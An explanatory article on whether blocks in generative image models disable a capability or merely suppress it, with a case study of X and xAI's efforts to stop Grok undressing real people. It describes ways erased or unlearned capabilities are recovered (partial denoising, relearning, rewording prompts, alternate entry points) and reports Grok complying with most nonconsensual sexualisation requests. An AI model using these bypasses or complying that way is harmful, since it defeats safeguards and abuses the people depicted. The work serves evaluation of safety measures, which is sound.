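# Can one capability of a deployed generative AI be disabled, or only hidden?

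## How a generative model becomes a product, and where a block can sit

Generative AI models produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Most people use them through a product, to which a company has added accounts, filters and an interface. When the product does something harmful, the company usually announces that it has blocked the behaviour. Nudification, the use of AI to make a realistic image of an identifiable person undressed, has prompted several such announcements. On 14 January 2026, after a global backlash over the chatbot Grok, the social media platform X announced "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

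If a company says that its image editor can no longer undress people, it may have retrained the model so that it draws such pictures badly or not at all. It may instead have left the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it, or only closed the feature to people without a subscription or to people in certain countries. A user whose request fails can't easily tell which of these the company did, but they have very different effects on the underlying ability. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the model works and what the company builds around it.

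### Weights, noise and text

A neural network is a long calculation. Software turns a sentence or a picture into numbers, the network multiplies and adds them with stored numbers, and software turns the result back into words or pixels. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters. During training, a program runs the calculation on an example, measures the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a huge number of times. The weights then normally stay fixed while people use the model. Nobody writes a rule for drawing a coat or a face. The model's ability to draw anything comes from the values that training gave its weights.

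Image editors have mostly relied on diffusion models since 2022, according to Zang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction-based Image Editing*, a survey of the field. A diffusion model learns from spoiled pictures. The training program takes a picture, mixes in random noise, and has the network estimate the noise. In symbols, the spoiled picture is

z_t = √α_t · z_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

where z_0 is the original, ε is the noise, and α_t sets the mixture. Near 1, the picture is almost clean; near 0, it is almost pure static. The network receives z_t, the step number t and a description of the picture, and training pushes its estimate towards the true ε.

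To make a new picture, the software runs the process in reverse. It starts from static, subtracts part of the noise that the network estimates, and feeds the result back in. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used 50 such steps per image in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025). The broad structure comes first and the fine detail later, which Lai, Song and colleagues describe as coarse-to-fine refinement in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025).

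Doing all this at full pixel resolution takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the strongest earlier models would take a single graphics processor 150 to 1,000 days. They reduced the computation by compressing the picture first. An encoder network shrinks the picture to a compact code, the noising and denoising happen on that code, and a decoder network expands the finished code into pixels. The widely used Stable Diffusion models work this way.

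The text prompt steers the denoising at every step. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Cross-attention layers inside the image network then match each part of the half-made picture against each piece of the text, drawing most heavily on the pieces that fit best. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of these layers. Each has one table of weights for the matching and another for the information passed into the picture, which makes 32 tables. *What Does Weight-Space Programming Add to Diffusion Editing?* (2026) treats those tables as something a short program can rewrite directly, so that a given phrase produces a different image.

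There is also a dial for how strongly the prompt pulls. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, had one network estimate the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and combined the two:

guided estimate = (1 + w) × (estimate with prompt) − w × (estimate without prompt)

When w is 0, the software uses the network's estimate with the prompt as it is. When w is 2, the software adds twice the difference between that estimate and the one made without the prompt. The picture then fits the prompt more closely, and repeated attempts look more alike. Software can also use this arithmetic as a block, by pushing each step away from an unwanted concept. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach, which changes the output but not the weights, inference guidance.

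### Adding a photograph

An image editor takes a photograph and a text instruction and returns an altered photograph. In a diffusion editor, the compressed photograph typically goes into the network alongside the noise, so each step depends on both the photograph and the instruction. Some editors have two guidance settings, one for how closely the result follows the photograph and one for how closely it follows the instruction. Zang and colleagues trace that arrangement to InstructPix2Pix, an early editor made by training Stable Diffusion further.

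Inpainting is a more local form of editing. The user or the software marks a region of the photograph, called the mask, and the model fills it with something that fits the surroundings and the prompt. If someone masks a parked car and asks for an empty street, the model invents a plausible piece of street rather than recovering what was behind the car.

The same is true when the mask covers clothing. The model generates a body to fit the real face and pose, so a nudified photograph contains no information about the person's actual body. The same general operation, replacing part of a picture while keeping the rest consistent, can change the colour of a coat or remove a stranger from a holiday photo. A company therefore can't simply delete an "undress" function, because there was probably never a separate one.

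Some image generators are autoregressive instead of diffusion-based. They build a picture piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as a language model writes a sentence. Hybrids combine the two methods. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is embedded in the language model GPT‑4o and can transform images given as input. In such a design, interpreting a request and generating the image may depend on many of the same weights, so a change aimed at one could affect the other.

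### One request through a hosted product

A hosted model is one that users reach only through the provider's website, app or programming interface. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and every request passes through whatever the provider has put around them. OpenAI's image product is the main example here because the company has published a fairly detailed account of its checks. Other companies arrange their checks differently. A user might make a harmless request, such as uploading a photograph of a friend in a red coat and asking for the coat to be made green.

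The first checks are whether the user's account has access to the feature and whether the provider offers it in the user's country. These checks don't depend on what is in the photograph of the coat. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, developers may have to verify their organisation before they can use its image models. In *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, a thread on Google's developer forum, matstops asked why a video request had failed, and the reply listed regional limits among the possible reasons. In the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, the only permitted setting for generating people with Google's Veo 3 and 3.1 video models was adults only.

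The prompt filter comes next and checks the request before the model generates anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a document on the product's safety measures, describes a language model that compares the request with the company's policy and lets an acceptable one, such as "Make the coat green," through to the image model.

In a chat product, a language model also decides whether to make a new image or edit one already in the conversation, and it may rewrite the user's instruction. In the developer guide's example, the original request is for a tabby cat hugging an otter in an orange scarf, and the rewritten version adds that both animals are cute and that the style is heartwarming. The image model therefore may not receive the words the user typed, and a filter placed before the rewriting checks different text from one placed after it.

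This language model can also decline a request. Companies teach it to refuse certain requests through further training, called refusal training, which changes its weights. Google's developer documentation distinguishes these refusals from filter blocks. If the model refuses, the developer usually gets an ordinary text reply saying that it can't make unsafe images. If a filter blocks the prompt or the finished image, the developer gets an error code that shows which of the two was blocked.

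OpenAI runs another check before a request reaches the image model. A separate model, which the company calls a safety reasoning model, examines the text and the uploaded photograph together. An image-editing tool needs this check because an instruction and a photograph can each seem harmless alone but be harmful together. The check still counts as a prompt filter, since the photograph is part of the request and the image model hasn't generated anything yet.

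Then the image model runs, and the coat turns green. Any block inside the weights takes effect at this step. The company may have left certain material out of the training data; OpenAI describes using classifiers to help keep explicit material out. The company may have used concept erasure, which edits an image model so that it no longer draws a chosen concept. Or it may have trained the model to handle bad requests differently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode trained to turn such requests into safe ones and draw those instead.

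After the image model makes a picture, a separate model called an output classifier inspects it and withholds it from the user if it breaks a rule. In OpenAI's system, the safety reasoning model also does this job. The forbidden image already exists on the company's servers by then, and the block only keeps it from reaching the user. Even an output classifier that works perfectly therefore leaves the image model as able as before to produce such images.

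Finally, the product delivers the image of the green coat. OpenAI attaches a record of the image's origin in a standard format, C2PA, and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. Both help people trace a picture to its source, but neither stops anyone from generating it.

| Block | Where it acts | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Account or location check | Before the product reads the request | No |
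| Prompt filter | On the text and any uploaded photograph | No |
| Refusal training | In the model that responds to the request | Yes |
| Leaving material out of training | In the model, from the start | It shapes them as they form |
| Concept erasure | In the image model, usually after training | Usually |
| Unlearning (training a model to lose knowledge or skills it has) | In the model, after training | Yes |
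| Inference guidance | During generation, at each denoising step | No |
| Output classifier | On the finished text or image, before delivery | No |

Concept erasure usually changes a model's weights, but researchers sometimes count inference guidance as a form of it. Pham and colleagues do so in a list of seven methods, two of which leave the weights unchanged.

### One model, several entry points

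The same image model often serves several products. OpenAI says that images generated through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface (API) carry the SynthID watermark. The API lets other companies' software send requests directly, so an app with an unfamiliar name may be running a well-known model. Developers using the API can send a prompt straight to the image model, or go through a language model that holds a conversation and rewrites the prompt before passing it on.

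Checks can differ between these routes, sometimes by design. OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images, but lets API developers choose between the standard strictness and a less restrictive setting labelled "low". A borderline request blocked under the standard setting might be allowed under "low", even though the model's weights are the same.

A company that relies on outer checks therefore has to install them at each entry point and keep them consistent. A change to the weights reaches every route that uses that version of the model. The restrictions that Kapoor quotes from X's safety team refer to two entry points, "the Grok account" and "Grok in X", but do not mention Grok's weights.

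### When the weights are public

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Rombach and colleagues released their trained models with their paper, and the public release of Stable Diffusion gave a very large number of people access to this kind of image generation. Someone who downloads such a model runs the denoising on their own computer, so there is no account to suspend and no company server between the request and the picture.

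Developers may ship a filter with the download, and many users will leave it on, but the filter is separate software and the image model produces pictures without it. The same is true of inference guidance, which is a few lines of arithmetic in the program that runs the model. According to Pham and colleagues, researchers moved on to methods that alter the weights because people with enough access to a model's parameters can evade guidance. Changes to the weights are stored in the model file and are copied with it.

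A company that hosts its model can also add a filter and have it apply to every user the same day. A developer who has released a model's weights can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one, and anyone who kept a copy can go on using it.

A change to the weights also may not last once the file is on someone else's computer, because whoever holds the weights can train them further. Pham and colleagues left retraining on enough pictures of an erased concept out of their tests because they considered it a trivial way to restore the concept.

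## What it would mean to disable a capability

Even a change to an image generator's weights may only block the usual way of producing the unwanted pictures, and leave most of what produced them in place. Company announcements nearly always describe behaviour, meaning what a model or product does in response to ordinary requests. A capability is what a model can produce under some input, setting or small modification, whether or not it normally does so. Cognitive scientists make a similar distinction between performance and competence. Firestone used it in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) to ask when a machine's odd failures reflect a real difference in its underlying capacities.

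### The missing dog

Suppose a developer edits an image generator so that it no longer draws dogs, and a request for a dog on a lawn now produces only a lawn. Lu and colleagues use dogs to explain why this result proves little. A diffusion model turns almost any text into a coherent picture, even a string of random letters, so the lawn could come from a model that has lost the ability to draw dogs or from one that still can but avoids drawing them.

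One way to test whether an edited model can still draw a dog is to give it an unfinished picture of one instead of relying on a written prompt. A tester can mask half the dog in a photograph and have the edited model fill the gap, or have the unedited model do the first few denoising steps of a dog picture and the edited model finish it. If a convincing dog appears, a good deal of the ability has survived. In tests by Lu and colleagues, a classifier recognised the supposedly erased concept in 4.4% of one edited model's pictures when the prompt simply asked for it, and in 62.1% when the unedited model had done the first 10 of the 50 steps.

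The half-made picture already shows part of the dog, so a model that had never seen a dog might also continue the fur and the outline fairly well. A fair test would give the same half-made picture to a model trained without pictures of dogs, and count only what the edited model does better. Many other tests need the same comparison, because a probe can add information to a model as well as extract it.

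Whether a capability has been disabled also depends on what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They identify a language model with its weights and architecture and treat content filters as part of its surroundings, so on their view a filter cannot remove a model's capability.

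The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a similar case that philosophers have argued about for decades. A fragile glass packed in protective material won't break when someone strikes it. Many philosophers say that the glass is still fragile and that the packing only blocks the breaking. Others, including Sungho Choi, reply that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Both sides agree that the glass would break if someone removed the packing and struck it. For AI models, the practical question is who can remove whatever blocks the capability. The provider can if the model is hosted, and anyone can if the weights are public.

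### A ladder of forgetting

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to make language models forget, describes three levels of forgetting, each matched to a kind of attacker. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. A grey-box attacker also knows something about the model's design or which unlearning method the developer applied. A white-box attacker has the weights and can inspect every step of the calculation.

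| Level in the survey | What is different about the model | How well it should hold | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural suppression | Ordinary prompts no longer bring out the material | Against black-box attackers who don't search hard | Friction or suppression |
| Representation-level attenuation | The traces inside the model are weaker | Raises the cost for grey-box attackers without stopping them | Suppression |
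| True forgetting | The model matches one trained without the material | Against everyone, including white-box attackers | Removal, roughly |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that no method they reviewed reliably reaches the top level. Their lower boundaries between levels are somewhat imprecise. For example, they list retraining on a small dataset among the grey-box attacks, although it also requires some way of training the model.

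Their bottom level includes both methods that alter the weights and methods that only alter the prompt or adjust the output, which need separate names. Here, suppression means a change inside the model that stops the behaviour while leaving much of what produces it in place. Friction is the extra time, skill, money or risk that a block imposes on someone who wants the blocked output. A prompt filter causes only friction, while suppression also causes friction because an attacker has to find a way to undo or get around it.

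The match at the top is only rough because true forgetting is about data, whereas a company that blocks nudification is worried about a skill. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would keep the term "machine unlearning" for the data version. If D is the training data and F is the part to forget, the standard is

distance(unlearned model, model retrained on D without F) ≤ τ

where τ is the difference that the developer is willing to tolerate. Training involves chance, so strictly the formula compares the range of models that each procedure would produce.

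A model can match one retrained without the unwanted data and still keep the skill. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a dataset of simple shapes, from which a developer wants to delete two circles and a star. A model retrained without those three shapes gets the star wrong but still recognises the two circles, because the data contains plenty of other circles. A perfectly unlearned model should therefore recognise them too. To remove the ability to recognise circles, the developer would have to aim for a model that had never seen one, and for a real behaviour it may be impossible to list all the relevant examples. Similarly, an image generator could match a model retrained without one collection of nude photographs and still draw nudity that it had learned from other pictures.

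*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) shows mathematically that deleting even a tiny share of the training data can cause a retrained model to learn features the original never had. The original model could therefore lose everything it learned from the deleted data and still not match the retrained one.

### Removal as a cost

Removal, as used here, is a change after which restoring the capability costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. As a ratio:

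restoration ratio = cost of restoring the capability ÷ cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it

A ratio near 1 means the capability was removed, and a ratio far below 1 means much of it survived. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes a related measure called "relearn time", the number of passes through the deleted data that a model needs to regain its original accuracy. The Anamnesis Index refines this measure by counting accuracy as regained once it comes within a set margin of the original.

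*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) made the comparison directly with small models that predict chess moves. Some were never trained to reply to a check. Others learned to and then lost the skill, either because the researchers stopped training them on it or because they applied an unlearning method. When the researchers then trained both groups on replies to check, the never-taught models needed 5 to 20 times as much data as the models that had once had the skill. That is a restoration ratio of 0.05 to 0.2, so most of the benefit of the original training had survived the skill's apparent loss. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) also found that a model relearned old associations faster than it learned matched new ones.

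If a model relearns a skill from ten examples, the skill may still have been removed, because a model can learn a new skill quickly when it already knows the subject well. The never-taught chess models, which already knew a lot about chess, learned to answer checks with less than 1% of the data that a model starting from random weights needed, not counting a short warm-up. The content of the examples matters more than their number. Shankar and colleagues describe a test by Łucki and colleagues in which ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject restored most of a language model's hazardous knowledge. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the material, so it must have been there already.

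Marosi and Antal saw the same thing with a proper control. They took chess models that had unlearned how to answer checks and briefly trained them further, using only other positions. Within 12 training steps, the models' score for choosing legal escapes over moves that left the king in danger rose to between 0.81 and 0.91 out of 1. The scores of the control models, which had never been taught to answer checks, changed by less than 0.03.

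A capability counts as removed if the model needs as much data to relearn it as a model that never had it would need to learn it. But a result in one case may not carry over to another. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten pictures, giving each 50 updates of relearning. Every unlearned model then produced less of the forgotten material than the retrained model on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of celebrities.

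Even if a model passes the test, the skill may be easy to put back. The better a model is at everything else, the less data it needs to learn a skill it was never taught. Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal for the capitals of countries from a model with 7 billion weights, then taught the capitals to copies saved at successively later points in its training. The last three copies needed 15%, 11% and 1.8% of the data that a fresh model needed. The survey therefore overstates the protection its top level gives against attackers who hold the weights, because even when a capability has been fully removed from a strong model, they can teach it again with little data.

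The definition of a capability as what a model can produce under some input is hardest to apply when a user can supply what the model lacks at run time. An image generator trained without images of whippets may draw a decent one if the user attaches three photographs of whippets. Any similar model would do just as well with the same photographs, so its success is not evidence that anything was left over from earlier training. A capability that had been removed would therefore still count as removed.

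In a soft token attack, the attacker adjusts the numbers that enter a language model directly, instead of typing words, until the model gives the wanted answer. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), reports that Chen and colleagues found this can make a model produce facts it has never seen. Because the attack supplies the answer through the input, its success doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

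Removing a capability from a model doesn't by itself make the product safe. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. To the person in a nudified photograph, it makes no difference whether the missing information came from the weights or from a reference picture. The encyclopedia gives a similar example of a foam dish that isn't fragile but still ends up in pieces whenever someone taps it, because a bystander who hates the sound of foam tears it apart.

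### Yes or no, or how much?

There is a good case for treating removal as a yes-or-no question. Someone who asks a company to delete their data wants to know whether it is gone, and comparing the model with one retrained without that data can answer that definitively, at least in principle. The measured effort needed to recover a capability also depends on which attacks are known, so it can fall when someone finds an easier one, even if the weights stay the same.

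Researchers can also examine the model's internals instead of measuring how much effort an attack takes. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) did this for 12 unlearning methods on models that classify images. It took the internal features that the original model used to recognise the forgotten class and restored them inside the unlearned model. If correct answers returned, the later layers could still use those features, and the class had only been suppressed. Accuracy can recover to varying degrees, so someone still has to decide how much recovery counts as suppression.

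Skills seem to come and go by degrees. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check later needed a quarter as much training as models that had seen none. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman similarly point out that one glass can be more disposed to break than another, a difference that "it would break if struck" can't express.

Measuring how hard a capability is to restore also gives a company information that a score on forbidden requests doesn't. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a measure that combines how badly a model does on the forgotten material with how hard that material is to train back in. Marosi and Antal took models that all scored close to the bottom on a withheld skill and tried to predict from those scores which of two models would be easier to teach. They were right 53% of the time, little better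 than chance.

Effort is the better measure for judging a company's block, because anyone relying on the block needs to know how much work it would take to undo. But a measurement covers only the methods people have tried, and an untried one may take less effort, so any finding that a capability has been removed is provisional. Some purposes may still require the stricter standard. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand real removal, while suppression may be enough to stop harmful answers.

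### What makes a block narrow

A narrow block stops the target behaviour and leaves other uses as good as before. Switching off an image generator would stop it from drawing dogs, but it would also stop every other use. Testing whether a block is narrow means checking subjects similar to the target as well as unrelated ones. A generator blocked from drawing dogs should still draw wolves, foxes and lawns as well as it did before.

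Before anyone can test whether a capability has been disabled, someone has to decide what that capability includes. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget how to make bombs should lose only the step-by-step instructions or much of the surrounding chemistry too. A developer who wants a model to forget Stephen King has to decide which to remove: the facts of his life, his novels, or other people's discussion of the films. These are policy choices, so more training data won't settle them. Two companies could apply the same method equally well and still disagree about whether it removed only what it should have.

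Tests that ask each question separately can miss damage to other capabilities. Ren and colleagues describe unlearned models that answered a harmless question correctly on its own but failed when it appeared next to a forbidden one. Stronger removal can also be less narrow. Lu and colleagues found that the image models that best resisted their attacks often did worse on unrelated concepts.

### Three measures for comparing blocks

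Whether a block works can depend on the access an attacker has, so the first step is to establish what access a bypass needs. That may be just an ordinary account, or it may be a developer's settings, a way to train the model further, or the weights themselves. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), unlearning reduced a language model's accuracy on the forgotten questions from 78.9% to zero. Jailbreaks, other prompt attacks, hints in the conversation and compressing the weights all failed to recover the material, so the block held against someone with only a chat window. Retraining the model could still bring the material back.

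Effort is the time, skill, data, computing power and money that the bypass takes. A single figure for it can mislead, because an attack may take an expert a month to design but everyone else only a few minutes to use once it is public. The number of training examples also understates the effort if good examples are hard to find.

The last measure is how much of the original quality comes back. A blurred shape that a classifier labels "dog" shows less recovery than a convincing photograph of a dog. Marosi and Antal give a clearer example. They filtered out 97% of the documents on Rust, a programming language, from a model's training text. At first, 18% of the model's attempts at Rust code compiled, against 45% for a model trained on everything. After further training on unfiltered text, the figures were 37% and 41%. The filtered model had recovered most of the skill, but this took an amount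 of text equal to 13% of its training data.

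## What happened when X blocked Grok from undressing people

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes Grok and also owned X when the problem began. People could use Grok's image tools through the Grok account on X, which replied to posts in public, through private sessions with Grok inside X, or through Grok's own app and website. X restricted the public account first and most heavily. Journalists and researchers then tried the other routes, with only the access an ordinary user has.

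### Counting the images

On 24 December 2025 Musk announced that Grok would include image and video editing, according to The New York Times' *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* (2026). A week later he shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests to Grok's public account surged. Many users asked it to undress women and children in photographs other people had posted. The account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to data from an analytics company reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

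Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the 4.4 million posts through two AI models, one to find images containing women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and counted sexualised images of men and children as well as women. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million.

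The same sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, the true total could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone, and any classification mistakes would add to the uncertainty.

The researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over an earlier 24-hour period, in the first week of January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The five other leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour, according to Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (2026). Oh's rate is fairly close to the 8,300 or so an hour implied by Conger and colleagues' count of 1.8 million images over nine days. But she classed 85% of the account's images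 as sexualised, roughly double their share. Her figures imply that the account produced under 8,000 images an hour in total, while it averaged about 20,000 an hour over the nine days, so she may have captured only part of its output.

All these counts cover more than nudification. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted swimwear as revealing clothing, and a classifier can't tell from a picture whether the person in it consented. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, provides indirect evidence on consent. Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, about 95% of them replies. In 97.5% of the replies, the person who mentioned Grok was not the author of the original post. That figure includes people who only wanted a question answered, but it is consistent with the many complaints from women who found altered pictures of themselves under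 their own posts.

### Three restrictions in six days

On 9 January, Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. But TechSpot (2026) reports that the restriction blocked free users only when they made requests to the Grok account in public replies. They could still edit images through X's website and app, and nothing changed in the standalone Grok app. Futurism, citing WIRED, reports that Grok's website also kept producing graphic sexual images for free.

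The restriction was an account check that required users of the public route to have a subscription (one victim told Nolan that hers cost $8 a month) and a payment method on file. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that the change turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Requiring payment could make users easier to identify, although Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, said that false details and temporary payment methods are easy to come by. He also said that the change put no meaningful limit on the model itself.

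The limit reduced the number of images, and Conger and colleagues describe the fall as significant. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on at the same rate, the limit alone would have cut the Grok account's output by nearly four fifths.

On 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The measures applied to subscribers too. X also said it would geoblock such images, refusing to generate them through the Grok account and "Grok in X" for users in places where they were illegal. In the UK, where they were illegal, users who tried to generate them got a short message saying that Grok couldn't generate that kind of image.

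The public account's images did change. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or bikinis, in about half of them in the last week of December, but in less than 10% by 13 and 14 January. Most of the fall must have come before the announcement, which doesn't quite fit X's version of events. X had probably begun tightening the system already. The subscription limit is a less likely explanation, since it would reduce the number of images but not the share that were sexualised, unless subscribers wanted noticeably different pictures from everyone else.

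The new restriction was also fairly narrow. Conger and colleagues found that the account now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

### What testers could still get

Several organisations checked Grok that month, mostly through the routes X had said less about. Reuters ran the fullest test, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports the results.

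| January 2026 | Tester | Entry point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (published) | WIRED and AI Forensics | Grok's website | Users were making fully explicit images |
| 13–14 | AI Forensics | Public Grok account on X | Under 10% of images showed people in minimal attire |
| About 15 | The Verge, as reported by TechSpot | X's mobile apps or websites, from the UK, with free accounts | Grok still undressed real women, often after a change of wording |
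| 14–16 | Reuters | Grok chatbot, from the US and UK | 45 sexualised images from 55 requests |
| 27–28 | Reuters | Grok chatbot, from the US and UK | 29 sexualised images from 43 requests |

For the Reuters test, nine reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to show the person in a sexually provocative or humiliating way. They invented stories in which the person had not consented. In 31 of the first 45 successful attempts, they had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that they would use the picture to degrade the person. The reporters didn't need a jailbreak. They only had to ask the chatbot instead of the public account.

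The reporters asked the chatbot for what X had just promised to stop on the Grok account. They didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their results can't show how it would have handled those. They started on the day of the announcement, so they may have sent some of the first batch before the new restrictions took effect. They sent the second batch after that, and 67% of those requests still worked, compared with 82% in the first. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. X and xAI did not say whether they had changed anything between the two batches.

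TechSpot reports that Grok would also still generate images of men in bikinis, although X's announcement had promised to protect "real people". Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) describes the safeguards as flimsy because they stopped the more obvious requests but not more inventive ones.

AI Forensics also examined 2,000 of users' conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported on 20 January that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals. The conversations don't show how common requests for such content were among all Grok users, but they leave little doubt that Grok could still produce it.

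After the January promises, NBC News still found dozens of nonconsensual sexualised images that users had posted publicly on X within a month, according to NewsX. That is far fewer than the millions in early January, but the two figures measure different things, and a journalist's search finds only some of the images.

In June, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. This is weaker evidence than a new test of Grok would be, because the images could date from before the January restrictions. However, Hutchinson (2026), in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images*, interprets WIRED's findings as showing that users could still make new ones in the app. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) adds that xAI removed the links WIRED had found, but removing a link does not stop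 the model from generating the same image again.

### What kind of block it was

Neither the subscription limit nor the geoblock changed the model. The "technological measures" are harder to classify, because X and xAI did not publicly explain how the measures worked. They could have been a prompt filter, an output classifier, new instructions to the chatbot, further training, or some combination. It is also not publicly known whether all of Grok's entry points used the same image model.

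The public account became much more restrained, while the chatbot still complied with most requests. These results suggest that the block was outside the image model's weights, because if every entry point shared one set of weights, changing them would have affected all of them. The Verge got past the block by rewording its requests, which is also consistent with a prompt filter, although rewording can also get past a model trained to refuse.

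The 24 requests that failed for Reuters are limited evidence of how the block worked. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven cases. In other cases it gave no response, returned a generic error message, or produced images of different people who appeared to be AI-generated. Several mechanisms could have produced these results, and some of the failures may have been ordinary faults.

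xAI may have retrained a model and used it only for the public account, where the edits had largely stopped. Even if it did, the company was still offering the public another model that could make the edits through a different entry point.

There was also a commercial reason not to change the weights. In August 2025 xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website, which let users generate adult content, including full nudity. Making the model unable to draw nudity would have ended that feature. To keep it, xAI needed a narrower block that allowed invented nude figures but stopped sexualised edits of real people. Such a block is harder to apply than a ban on all sexual images, and because a photograph doesn't show whether the person consented, some requests will always be difficult to judge. The Reuters requests weren't among them, because the reporters generally told Grok that the person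 had not agreed.

### The comparison with other chatbots

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All of them declined to produce any images, typically with a warning about nonconsensual content. Other large companies could therefore block plainly worded requests of this kind in January 2026, and xAI had either not managed to do so in its chatbot or not chosen to.

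Reuters reported no attempt to get around the other chatbots' refusals, so its test doesn't show how well they would resist a determined user. It also didn't test whether they refuse legitimate requests, such as a swimwear shop asking to edit pictures of a model who has agreed to it. And the refusals are not evidence that the underlying models can't produce the images Reuters requested.

The case is fairly good evidence of xAI's and X's priorities. AI Forensics points out that the two companies had the same owner and were already coordinating, and that users had needed only simple, direct prompts, so the misuse was foreseeable. The newsletter Indicator counted at least 30 posts on 7 and 8 January in which Musk celebrated Grok's growth and features, while the public account was still producing the images. The companies also restricted one entry point and left the next one open, which shows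 how far they were willing to go to stop the misuse. The case doesn't show whether a more thorough block would have held, because xAI hadn't installed one that anyone could test.

X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. Musk said anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and on 14 January he publicly invited people to try to break Grok's image moderation. He also said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors generated by Grok. The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children doesn't directly contradict him, because it includes children in swimwear or underwear. But later that month AI Forensics examined material that was mostly nude or sexual, found images of people it suspected were minors, and reported them to the French authorities. When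 Reuters sent xAI its findings, the company repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies".

### Investigations and lawsuits

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act on 12 January 2026. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" and said the investigation would continue. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also planned to audit X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled. Such an audit could test the block more systematically than reporters can.

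On 3 February, however, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, where testers had most success. The Act generally covers a chatbot's images only if users can share them with one another on the service, if they come from a web search, or if they are pornographic, in which case the provider must check users' ages. The same day, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a broader investigation into X and xAI. It covers Grok's development and deployment, including whether there were appropriate safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

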